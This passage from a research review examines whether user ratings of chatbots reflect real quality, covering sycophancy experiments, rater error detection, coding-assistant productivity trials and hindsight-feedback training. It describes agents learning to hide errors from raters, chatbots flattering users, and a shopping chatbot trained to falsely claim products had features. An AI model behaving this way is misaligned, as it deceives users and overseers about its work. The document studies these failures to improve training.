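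Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions did no better than the default. In the study's adjusted figures, the most sycophantic version was about 0.03 points ahead of the default on respect and 0.12 behind on satisfaction. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a quarter-point gain in respect, but a large gain is unlikely.

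The "accuracy-approval gap" that Naveed and Fain report is between two measurements of the same assistant on different tasks. The raters were discussing questions without a correct answer, and they never had to choose between a true reply and a pleasant one. The instruction to put accuracy first may also have made the assistant colder. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary agreement and tone separately, so users may have objected more to the assistant's tone than to its disagreement.

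The accuracy-first version, which users liked less, did not clearly help people write better. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. Their writing improved by 0.34 points out of five with the accuracy-first version and by 0.29 with the default, and the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. These were simple emails, though, and useful criticism might have mattered more in a harder task.

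Making a chatbot more sycophantic than its default can even lower its ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chose alone, and others talked it over with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and a version instructed to be more sycophantic was 59 points more likely to. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that is weaker.

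Despite its bias, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average. In tasks with a correct answer, it raised their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone, so those who rated it as useful had some reason to. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as users want.

If sycophancy has several parts, it is easier to see why more flattery would stop improving ratings. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people across three studies to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and describe the chatbot's behaviour. Their answers fell into three groups, covering excitement to talk, fawning and uncritical agreement. People tended to think well of a chatbot they saw as excited to talk and less well of one they saw as fawning, while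 the pattern for uncritical agreement was mixed. Instructions to be more sycophantic probably increase all three, so the fawning could cancel the benefit of the enthusiasm. However, these participants were reading other people's conversations, and people may find flattery harder to spot when they receive it themselves.

### Small rewards for flattery

Prolific's data come from 23,707 people, far more than took part in any of these experiments. They cover 51 ordinary models without special instructions and about 50,000 votes that named a winner. A language model scored the conversations for features such as flattery, length and substance, which is Prolific's term for how well the answer achieved the user's goal.

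Prolific then compared two kinds of win. In a "taste win", the more effective answer won without the help of length or flattery. In a "cheap win", the winner was less effective but longer or more flattering. There were 2.5 taste wins for every cheap win. Most votes seem to have been neither kind, so the ratio doesn't mean that people chose the better answer 2.5 times as often as the worse one. Prolific says that surface appeal decided 6.6 per cent of contests, rising towards 9 per cent, and that the lead of taste wins shrank from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. If both sets of figures refer to the same votes, the two kinds make up about a quarter of the total, and the ratio may now be closer to 1.7 to 1. Prolific explains that models have become more alike in substance, so surface appeal decides more contests.

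The ratio warrants caution because a language model scored the answers for "substance", and Prolific did not check whether they were correct. The company also has a commercial interest in the view that ordinary people judge AI well. It does not release the conversations, so outsiders cannot rescore them.

Across all the votes Prolific analysed, an answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning, or a 57 per cent chance instead of 50 if the two were otherwise equal. Once Prolific allowed for each model's overall strength, the odds ratio fell to 1.12, or a 53 per cent chance. Prolific treats the lower figure as the real effect and attributes the rest to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That explanation is hard to follow, because weak models lose more often, so their flattery should have lowered the overall figure. The higher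 overall figure implies that the more sycophantic models tended to win. If flattery was part of the reason they won, allowing for their strength removes some of its effect, and 1.12 is too low.

The studies look less contradictory when one sets out what each of them compared.

| Study | Less agreeable | More agreeable | Which people rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user's actions | Affirms them | The affirming one |
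| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Default model | The default |
| Naveed and Fain | Default model | Told to be sycophantic | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default model | Told to be more sycophantic | The default |
| Prolific | Less sycophantic of two ordinary models | More sycophantic of the two | The more sycophantic, by a little |

The simplest explanation is that approval rises as an assistant goes from disapproving to about as agreeable as today's ordinary models, then levels off or falls. Cheng and colleagues compared assistants within the range where approval rises. The affirming chatbot in their live chats endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The instructions to be more sycophantic took the assistant past the point where approval stops rising. Prolific's models differ much less, and among them a slightly more flattering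 answer can still have a small advantage, especially when two answers are otherwise close. The tasks and scales vary too much to establish the exact relationship, and it may well be different for people who want comfort and people who want a contract checked.

Voters can prefer substance and still reward flattery, and a reward model that learns from their votes will then reward both. Prolific's overall odds ratios were 1.49 for substance and 1.33 for sycophancy, or 0.40 and 0.29 points per standard deviation on the logarithmic scale that the Bradley–Terry model uses. An answer one standard deviation more flattering than another could therefore be about 0.7 standard deviations lower in substance and still win half the time. With the lower estimates, 1.28 and 1.12, it could be about 0.5 standard deviations lower.

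An advantage of this size hardly affects a ranking. When Prolific adjusted its ranking for flattery, length and unfounded confidence, the new order had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one. The advantage matters more in training, which makes a model produce more of whatever earns reward. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that the resulting model can be too agreeable. If models across the industry became more agreeable, leaderboards would be poor at detecting it, because they compare models only with each other.

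## Can people detect the faults in what they rate?

Raters who care about accuracy can mark an answer down only for the errors they notice. Suppose that a share $c$ of a chatbot's answers is correct and raters approve all of those, and that they notice the error in a share $d$ of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then

$$A = c + (1 - c)(1 - d)$$

If half of a system's answers are correct, and raters approve all of those but catch only 60 per cent of the wrong ones, approval is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70 per cent. If approval rises to 80 per cent for a new version, it could be because 67 per cent of the answers are now correct and raters are as alert as before. It could also be because half are still wrong but the errors are harder to spot, so raters catch only 40 per cent of them. The approval rate alone wouldn't show which had happened. Users would eventually notice the difference, because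 17 per cent of the approved answers are wrong in the first case and 38 per cent in the second.

The share of answers that raters reject is $(1 - c)d$, the error rate multiplied by the detection rate, so halving either one halves the rejections. To separate the two, a company needs an independent estimate of one, for example from experts who check a sample of answers. Real raters also reject some correct answers, which adds a third unknown.

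### Confident errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They had five models of the time summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and varied the tone with instructions that the raters did not see. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked the answers for errors and could look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

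| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | The researchers found them in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. If the researchers were right, and every error the crowdworkers reported was real, $d$ was about 0.57 for cautious answers, 0.21 for ordinary ones and 0.09 for assertive ones.

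These detection rates are rough. Judging from their percentages, the researchers seem to have checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each tone, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 per cent could be six errors against fourteen. They also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. Several crowdworkers judged each answer and the most common verdict counted, so the others could outvote one who had spotted an error. Still, the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive answers that these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

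Hosking and colleagues also varied how complex the language was, thinking that long words might make an answer seem more trustworthy. This made little difference to the number of factual errors crowdworkers reported.

A separate group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. An earlier experiment in the same paper compared overall scores with specific faults. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors, which take more work to notice, lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in answers written for a different prompt, although those answers were no less true. They seem to have formed a general impression first and then judged the facts by it, much like the halo effect in Prolific's data.

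The models in this study are long out of date, so its error rates don't apply to current ones. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, but this may not make ratings more accurate, because the remaining errors could be the hardest for raters to catch.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Many chatbots now cite web pages, which should make errors easier to detect. Readers can see at a glance how many citations an answer has, but to check one they have to open the page and compare it with the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether votes are affected by the number of citations and by whether the cited pages support the claims. The paper is named after a section of Chatbot Arena where visitors compared two unnamed models, usually both with web access. That section collected more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025, and answers with more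 citations tended to win.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to split the answers into claims and classify the page cited for each claim as supporting it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. They added the number of each kind of citation to a Bradley–Terry model. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so a one-unit advantage in either kind, on the study's scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 57 per cent. Contradicting citations had no clear effect, either because voters missed them or because there were too few to measure an effect.

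Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A model that searches more widely may write better answers and also cite more pages, including irrelevant ones. A claim with an irrelevant citation can still be true, so people who preferred such an answer did not necessarily reward an error. But they were mistaken if they took the citation as a sign that someone could verify the claim.

There is also evidence that voters recognise better-informed answers. The researchers entered two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web access and one without, in the general section of Chatbot Arena, and hid the citations. The versions did about equally well overall, but on factual questions people preferred the one with web access. They may have recognised that its information was better, but they may also have liked its exact dates, names and figures, which make an answer look well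 researched whether or not they are right.

Three experts judged 100 of the Search Arena comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users' votes 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since only the person who wrote the prompt knows exactly what she wanted.

### Code that runs

A program can work perfectly and still be easy to break into, so programmers can miss security flaws even though running the code should make them better at detecting faults than someone reading a summary. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave people security-related programming tasks, with or without an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

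Other early studies suggest that the size of this problem varies. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment in which people who wrote C code with an assistant produced only 10 per cent more security bugs than those without one, and a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 37 to 27 per cent. Coding tools have changed greatly since then, so these studies are better evidence that programmers can overlook security holes than of how many holes today's tools leave.

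People's preferences can be a poor guide even to whether a tool helps them finish their work. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks. Some worked without AI help. The others had one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers recorded how long each task took, how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, and how helpful people said the model was.

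People working alone took 400 seconds per task on average. Those using CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, and those using the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds more. The 64-second difference could be due to chance, but the evidence from the chat window is firmer. People using the larger model there were 23 per cent faster than people using the smaller one (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 39 per cent).

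People showed no preference for the larger model despite this advantage. They accepted 5 per cent of its suggestions and 9 per cent of the smaller model's, and copied code from 27 per cent of its chat messages and 29 per cent of the smaller model's. They rated the larger model 3.3 out of 10 for helpfulness and the smaller one 4.2. The differences in accepting and copying were not statistically significant, so these results are not enough to say that people preferred the worse model.

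Users complained that the larger model's suggestions ignored the rest of their code or were in the wrong programming language, and that its chat replies were slow, taking about ten seconds instead of five. These are fair complaints that a company would want to know about, but the model still saved users time overall.

Preferences and performance partly agreed. Of the three models that suggested code as people typed, GPT-3.5 had the highest acceptance rate, and its users also saved the most time. Acceptance was a weaker guide to performance than whether people kept the code, because programmers often accept a suggestion just to look at it properly and then delete it. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama were more likely to still be in the code up to a minute later than those from the smaller CodeLlama, which matches the results on speed.

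### Judging how much time a tool saves

A developer who has just finished a task with AI knows roughly how long it took, but has to guess how long it would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared such guesses with measurements. In a trial run by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for that task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

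Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut the time by 20 per cent. A task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 without it, but a developer who believed in a 20 per cent saving would have guessed about 149.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the tasks took, both with and without AI. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they were wrong about the difference AI made, and many hours of using it barely changed their minds.

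Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. If so, they could reasonably like the tool even though it slowed them down, and a high rating from them would be a valid measure of comfort but not of speed.

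Becker and colleagues caution against generalising from the slowdown. Their developers knew the code extremely well and had to meet high standards, which left less for AI to add than in a new or unfamiliar project. The tools have also improved. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR estimates that AI reduced task time by 18 per cent for developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase) and by 4 per cent for new recruits (from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase).

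METR considers these figures unreliable, and the true savings may well be larger. Developers kept some work out of the experiment because they expected AI to speed it up. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many also now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but its data "are only very weak evidence" of how much.

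Other evidence suggests that the 2025 slowdown no longer describes the typical effect of AI. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree.

It is less clear whether developers have become better at judging their own speed. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimated that AI made tasks 6 per cent faster overall, and 12 per cent faster where developers had predicted a substantial time saving. Developers' forecasts may therefore help indicate which tasks AI helps with, even if they are wrong about the size of the saving.

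### When the rater sees only part of the work

The developers in these studies could at least read all the code before accepting it, but an AI agent that searches the web, edits files and runs commands does many things its user never sees. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically the effects of using RLHF to train such a system on ratings from people who see only part of its work.

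Their rater is sensible but only partly informed. She reads a log of what the agent did, considers the different courses of events that could have produced it, and averages their values according to how likely she thinks each one is:

$$\text{apparent value of a log} = \sum_s B(s \mid \text{log}) \times G(s)$$

Here $G(s)$ is the true value of a course of events $s$, and $B(s \mid \text{log})$ is the probability she assigns to $s$ after reading the log. Training raises the apparent value because her ratings depend on it.

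In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. The agent can install CUDA normally, which logs any error, or suppress the error messages, which leaves no trace of a failure. A successful installation appears in the log either way.

Suppose installing only the driver is worth 1 point and installing both the driver and CUDA is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4 if the log shows the failure and −5 if the agent hid it, because the user dislikes having failures hidden. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install it and that it hid a failure. She therefore values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5), or −2.

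| What the agent does | True value on average | Apparent value on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors looks best to the rater, so training on her ratings teaches the agent to hide them, even though logging them is the best policy. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the rater overestimate its work more than she would under the best policy, so its work looks better to her. In the approval formula, the agent has lowered $d$ without raising $c$.

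A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If she were more than five-sixths sure that a log that didn't mention CUDA meant a hidden failure, she would value it below −4, and the agent would do better to show the error.

However, a rater's suspicion can also encourage a useless display of effort. Suppose the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, and the rater is 90 per cent sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, but the rater would value the resulting log at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater would value it correctly. Since −2.5 is the highest apparent value available, the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an agent gives up true value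 so that the rater underestimates its work less.

In a second example, the agent clutters the log instead. It has to install NumPy, a Python package. A successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked and adds pages of output that the user would rather not read. If she doubts that a silent log means success, the agent gets a higher rating by turning on detailed logging. If she is very trusting, it gets its highest rating by not installing NumPy at all, because she will assume that it did.

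The paper proves that these two faults cover all the cases of a certain kind, and the reasoning is short. On average,

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

If training produces a system that looks better than the best system but is worse, then the rater must overestimate it more than the best system (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

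The theorem doesn't show how often real systems behave like this. Lang and colleagues ran their two examples with simulated raters, and the trained agents behaved as the theory predicted, except in a few settings of the NumPy example. Real raters are less consistent, and the researchers expect the problems to be at least as bad with them. A later section describes how Wen and colleagues tested RLHF with real people who had limited time to check answers.

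The rater goes wrong because she has mistaken beliefs about the agent as well as a limited view of what it does. Nobody knows exactly how a new model behaves, but a rater who did, and who reasoned perfectly, would give ratings that were right on average even if she saw nothing. In the CUDA example, she would know that the agent always tries the installation and hides its errors, so she would treat silence as a failure.

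A developer that knew what its raters believed could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues tested such a correction in four simulated cases, and it led to the best policy in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA case in the table, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The ratings therefore contain no information about which the rater would prefer, and some reward functions that fit them perfectly still favour hiding errors. Letting raters see more of what the agent did could help, but collecting more ratings of the same logs would not.

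## Do immediate ratings predict later outcomes?

A user who rates a chatbot's answer at the end of the chat may not yet know how following it will turn out. Her rating then depends on the outcome she expects, and much of that expectation comes from the answer itself. A chatbot can therefore get a better rating by making her more optimistic, even if the outcome is no better.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from simulated online shops. In one, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. Option A costs $1,807 and option B costs $1,475, and both play 3D films. Option C costs $953, and its description doesn't mention 3D. One chatbot tells her that all three play 3D films, so she picks C. Another tells her that C's description doesn't include this information, and she picks B.

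Suppose that a television is worth $2,000 to her if it plays 3D films and $600 if it doesn't. She would gain $525 by buying B. With C, she would gain $1,047 if the chatbot were right and lose $353 if it were wrong. If she is 95 per cent sure that the chatbot is right, she expects to gain $977 from C. But C turns out not to play 3D films, so she loses $353.

| | False claim, buys C | Honest answer, buys B |
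|---|---|---|
| Gain she expects when the chat ends | $977 | $525 |
| Gain after delivery | −$353 | $525 |

If her ratings follow these gains, the false claim gets the higher rating at the end of the chat and the lower one after delivery. Write $p$ for how sure she is that C plays 3D films. At the end of the chat, she prefers the false answer if

$$1047p - 353(1-p) > 525$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above 0.63. A chatbot that raises her confidence from 50 to 95 per cent changes which answer she prefers without changing the television.

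In Lang and colleagues' examples, the rater misjudged an agent because she saw only part of what it had done. This customer has seen the whole conversation, but waiting for the delivery would help her rate it more accurately.

### Student evaluations and later courses

Students evaluate their professors before they know how well they have been prepared for harder courses. Researchers usually struggle to check these evaluations against later results, because good students may choose good professors and weak students may avoid the harder courses. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoided both problems by using records from the United States Air Force Academy.

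The academy assigned students at random to the professors of its required courses. Even students who planned to study humanities had to take later courses in mathematics, science and engineering. Professors teaching the same course used the same syllabus and exam. In mathematics, the same professor marked a given exam question for every student, so a lenient marker could not favour his own class. The data cover 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The main results concern introductory calculus, where professors could not set their own graded work.

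Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor improved students' results in calculus and in later courses that built on it. They also ranked the professors by students' average rating of how effectively the professor had helped them learn. This ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with the ranking by calculus results and −0.31 with the ranking by later results. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the student evaluations.

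Professors with higher evaluations therefore tended to have students who did better in the same course but worse in later ones. The pattern held for all six evaluation questions that Carrell and West report, although three of the six negative links with later results were significant only at the 10 per cent level. They tentatively suggest that less experienced professors taught more closely to the exam, which all professors saw in advance, while experienced ones covered more material and gave students a deeper understanding. Consistent with this, associate and full professors had worse calculus results than lecturers but better later results, by about 0.7 standard deviations of the professor estimates in each case.

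The differences for students were small. A calculus professor who was one standard deviation better than average raised calculus results by about 0.05 standard deviations, or 0.6 percentage points, and professors' effects on results in later courses varied by about as much. Given the correlation of −0.31 between ratings and those later effects, a professor rated one standard deviation higher would lower later results by about 0.2 percentage points.

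It is also unclear to what extent professors who improved their students' calculus results worsened their later ones. Professors' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of −0.68, but the variances and covariance in Carrell and West's statistical model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance was not statistically significant. In the abstract of an earlier version, which covers all subjects, Carrell and West call student evaluations "poor predictors" of later achievement, a weaker claim than that higher evaluations predict lower achievement. The safest conclusion is that evaluations did not help identify the professors whose students would do well later.

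Students can misjudge their learning even when a test follows immediately. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared polished lectures with classes in which physics students at Harvard worked through problems. Students scored higher on a test after the active classes but felt that they had learned less. The researchers attribute this to the extra mental effort of active learning, which students took as a sign that they were learning poorly. Users might for the same reason give lower ratings to a chatbot that makes them work out an answer, but the study did not test this.

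### Following people who take a chatbot's advice

Acting on a chatbot's advice is a stronger sign of approval than clicking a thumbs-up, but the advice may not help. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) put the main result of their randomised trial in the paper's title: *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Participants talked with an AI for 20 minutes and reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships, according to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Sharma and colleagues write that neither this trial nor one by Kirk and colleagues (2025), which also studied sustained use of AI, found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being.

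But general well-being is a demanding standard. Good advice on asking for a pay rise could get someone the rise without making her measurably happier. These trials are therefore stronger evidence that popular advice doesn't improve people's lives overall than that the advice is bad.

Ratings can also change over time for reasons unrelated to outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version remembered nothing from earlier days, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a survey the participant had filled in. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than the version they had.

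A change in a user's ratings between her first day and her fifth doesn't necessarily mean that she has found out whether the advice worked. She may just have become used to the chatbot. The people still rating on the fifth day may also differ from those who started. Akbulut and colleagues removed anyone who missed a session, and dissatisfied users of an ordinary product can leave.

Keeping participants in longer studies is difficult. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 486 American undergraduates, who answered surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks. At week six, 74 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other were still responding, and 66 per cent of all participants completed all four surveys. The similar dropout rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group.

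In a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, described in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), participants received gift vouchers every week, and 81 of 87 stayed in the trial. They were split into three groups of 26 to 28 people. With groups this small, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two of them only if the difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would be a very large effect for a chatbot. Collecting thousands of thumbs-up ratings costs a company much less than following a few hundred people for two months, which helps to explain why ratings are so common.

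### Ratings of conversations that may mislead users

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of later harm in a sample of more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model classified each interaction for "disempowerment potential", which covers three ways a conversation could lead someone astray. The AI might distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that her colleagues are secretly watching her. It might make a moral judgement for her, such as declaring that her partner is toxic. Or it might take over a personal action, such as writing the message that ends the relationship.

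The researchers also used the classifier to find evidence that the harm had already happened, which they call actualised disempowerment. For example, a user might describe acting on a false belief or write that she regretted sending a message.

| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
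| Signs of an action that went against the user's values | Well below average |
| Signs of a value judgement that was not the user's own | Well below average |

One would expect this pattern if ratings depend on what users know at the time. A user whom a chatbot has misled into believing that her colleagues are watching her doesn't know she was misled and may be grateful for its help, while a user who has sent a message and seen the reply knows how it turned out.

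However, the way the classifier worked explains part of the pattern. It often identified distorted actions and value judgements by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just written that they regret taking the chatbot's advice is likely to click thumbs-down. It also counted remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user would make, as a sign of a false belief. The data therefore do not show that a person's rating falls once they learn the outcome. As the researchers point out, the data also don't include the regret of users who changed their minds later and never came back to say so.

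Another limit is that each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user who got a useful letter and one piece of unwise flattery may have been rating the letter. The researchers also had no alternative answers to compare. A frightened user might have rated a chatbot even higher if it had been kind and gently questioned her belief.

Differences in who leaves ratings could also matter. If programmers mostly leave ratings when their code fails, the average approval rate will be low, and conversations about relationships will look popular by comparison. Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across all subject areas, which makes this explanation less likely. But within each area, people whose beliefs the chatbot has confirmed may still be more likely to leave a rating when they are pleased.

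The classifier is another source of error. More than 95 per cent of its labels fell within one level of a human's label, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. The classifier could therefore have labelled many mild cases as moderate, which would put them in the group with above-average ratings.

These results are mainly useful as a warning that thumbs ratings can miss potential harm. Users would probably have rated these conversations lower if they had noticed and disliked the potential for harm, but they rated them higher. Cheng and colleagues' experiments provide stronger evidence about cause because they randomly assigned people to supportive or critical replies. However, they measured people's intentions in the same session, not what happened later.

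### Training on hindsight feedback

One way to deal with the timing problem is to ask for the rating after the outcome, but this hindsight feedback is slow to collect from real users. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome. They apply this method, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), to a shopping task.

1. The chatbot answers a customer's questions about three products. It can see a table of their features, but the customer cannot.
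2. Another language model plays the customer and decides which product to buy, if any.
3. The simulation reveals the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature that the customer needs.
4. The simulated customer, having dealt with the chatbots of two shops, says which service was more satisfying.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer that the customer preferred.

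For comparison, the researchers trained chatbots on immediate feedback, without the third step. They collected 10,000 preference judgements for training in each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models now long out of date.

Liang and colleagues scored each shopping outcome on what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. The results below are for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

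| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback received almost perfect ratings, but the average utility for its simulated customers was −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71 per cent of them bought something that lacked the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they did not have. Training on hindsight feedback gave lower satisfaction but positive utility. The results went in the same direction for restaurants and courses, and with a training method that does not use a separate reward model.

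These customers were language models, so the results apply to real people only if they behave the same way. Liang and colleagues checked this in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of people in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched theirs 95 per cent of the time. Ten scenarios is a small test, because a simulated customer that agreed with the majority in only 70 per cent of all scenarios would still have about a 3 per cent chance of agreeing in all ten.

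Two hundred people then used chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback, and half used the version trained on hindsight. Participants had to find a product with a particular feature. They asked the chatbot about it, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

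| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (share returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings showed no clear difference between the two chatbots. With about 100 people using each, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.3 points. A company that compared the versions by end-of-chat ratings would have had no reason to avoid the one whose advice most buyers later regretted following.

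How well the first ratings predicted outcomes also depended on the chatbot. For the version trained on hindsight, people who gave higher first ratings tended to make better purchases. For the version trained on immediate feedback, there was no significant relationship. This makes sense because users' expectations are less reliable when the chatbot makes things up about the products. A company that finds its ratings predict outcomes therefore cannot assume they will continue to do so as it trains the chatbot to raise them.

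The experiment was a limited test of hindsight because it took about five minutes, nobody spent their own money or waited for a delivery, and the researchers gave each participant one clear requirement. The study also used only ten scenarios, so its very small p-values, calculated as if each participant were independent evidence, overstate the certainty of the results. But the differences after the outcome were large and in the direction the simulations had predicted.

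The training covered only shopping conversations but also had some effect outside them. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong

A simulation will sometimes get the outcome wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors do less damage than a customer's mistakes, because the chatbot cannot influence them. The researchers can leave the conversation out of the simulator's input, so if the chatbot falsely claims that a television plays 3D films, it may persuade the customer without changing whether the simulated television plays them.

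Random errors in the simulator weaken this conclusion but don't reverse it unless they are too common. In the television example, if the simulator were wrong about 3D in 20 per cent of cases, the honest answer would lead to an average gain of $245 and the false claim to an average loss of $73. The honest answer would have the better average result until the error rate reached about 31 per cent. This fits the finding that the weaker, less accurate simulator still produced a chatbot with positive utility.

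Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the simulator always treated option C as able to play 3D films, every customer who bought C would appear to gain $1,047, and the chatbot would learn to recommend it. Hiding the conversation from the simulator does not prevent this, because training rewards whatever the simulator overvalues, even when the chatbot cannot influence its estimates.

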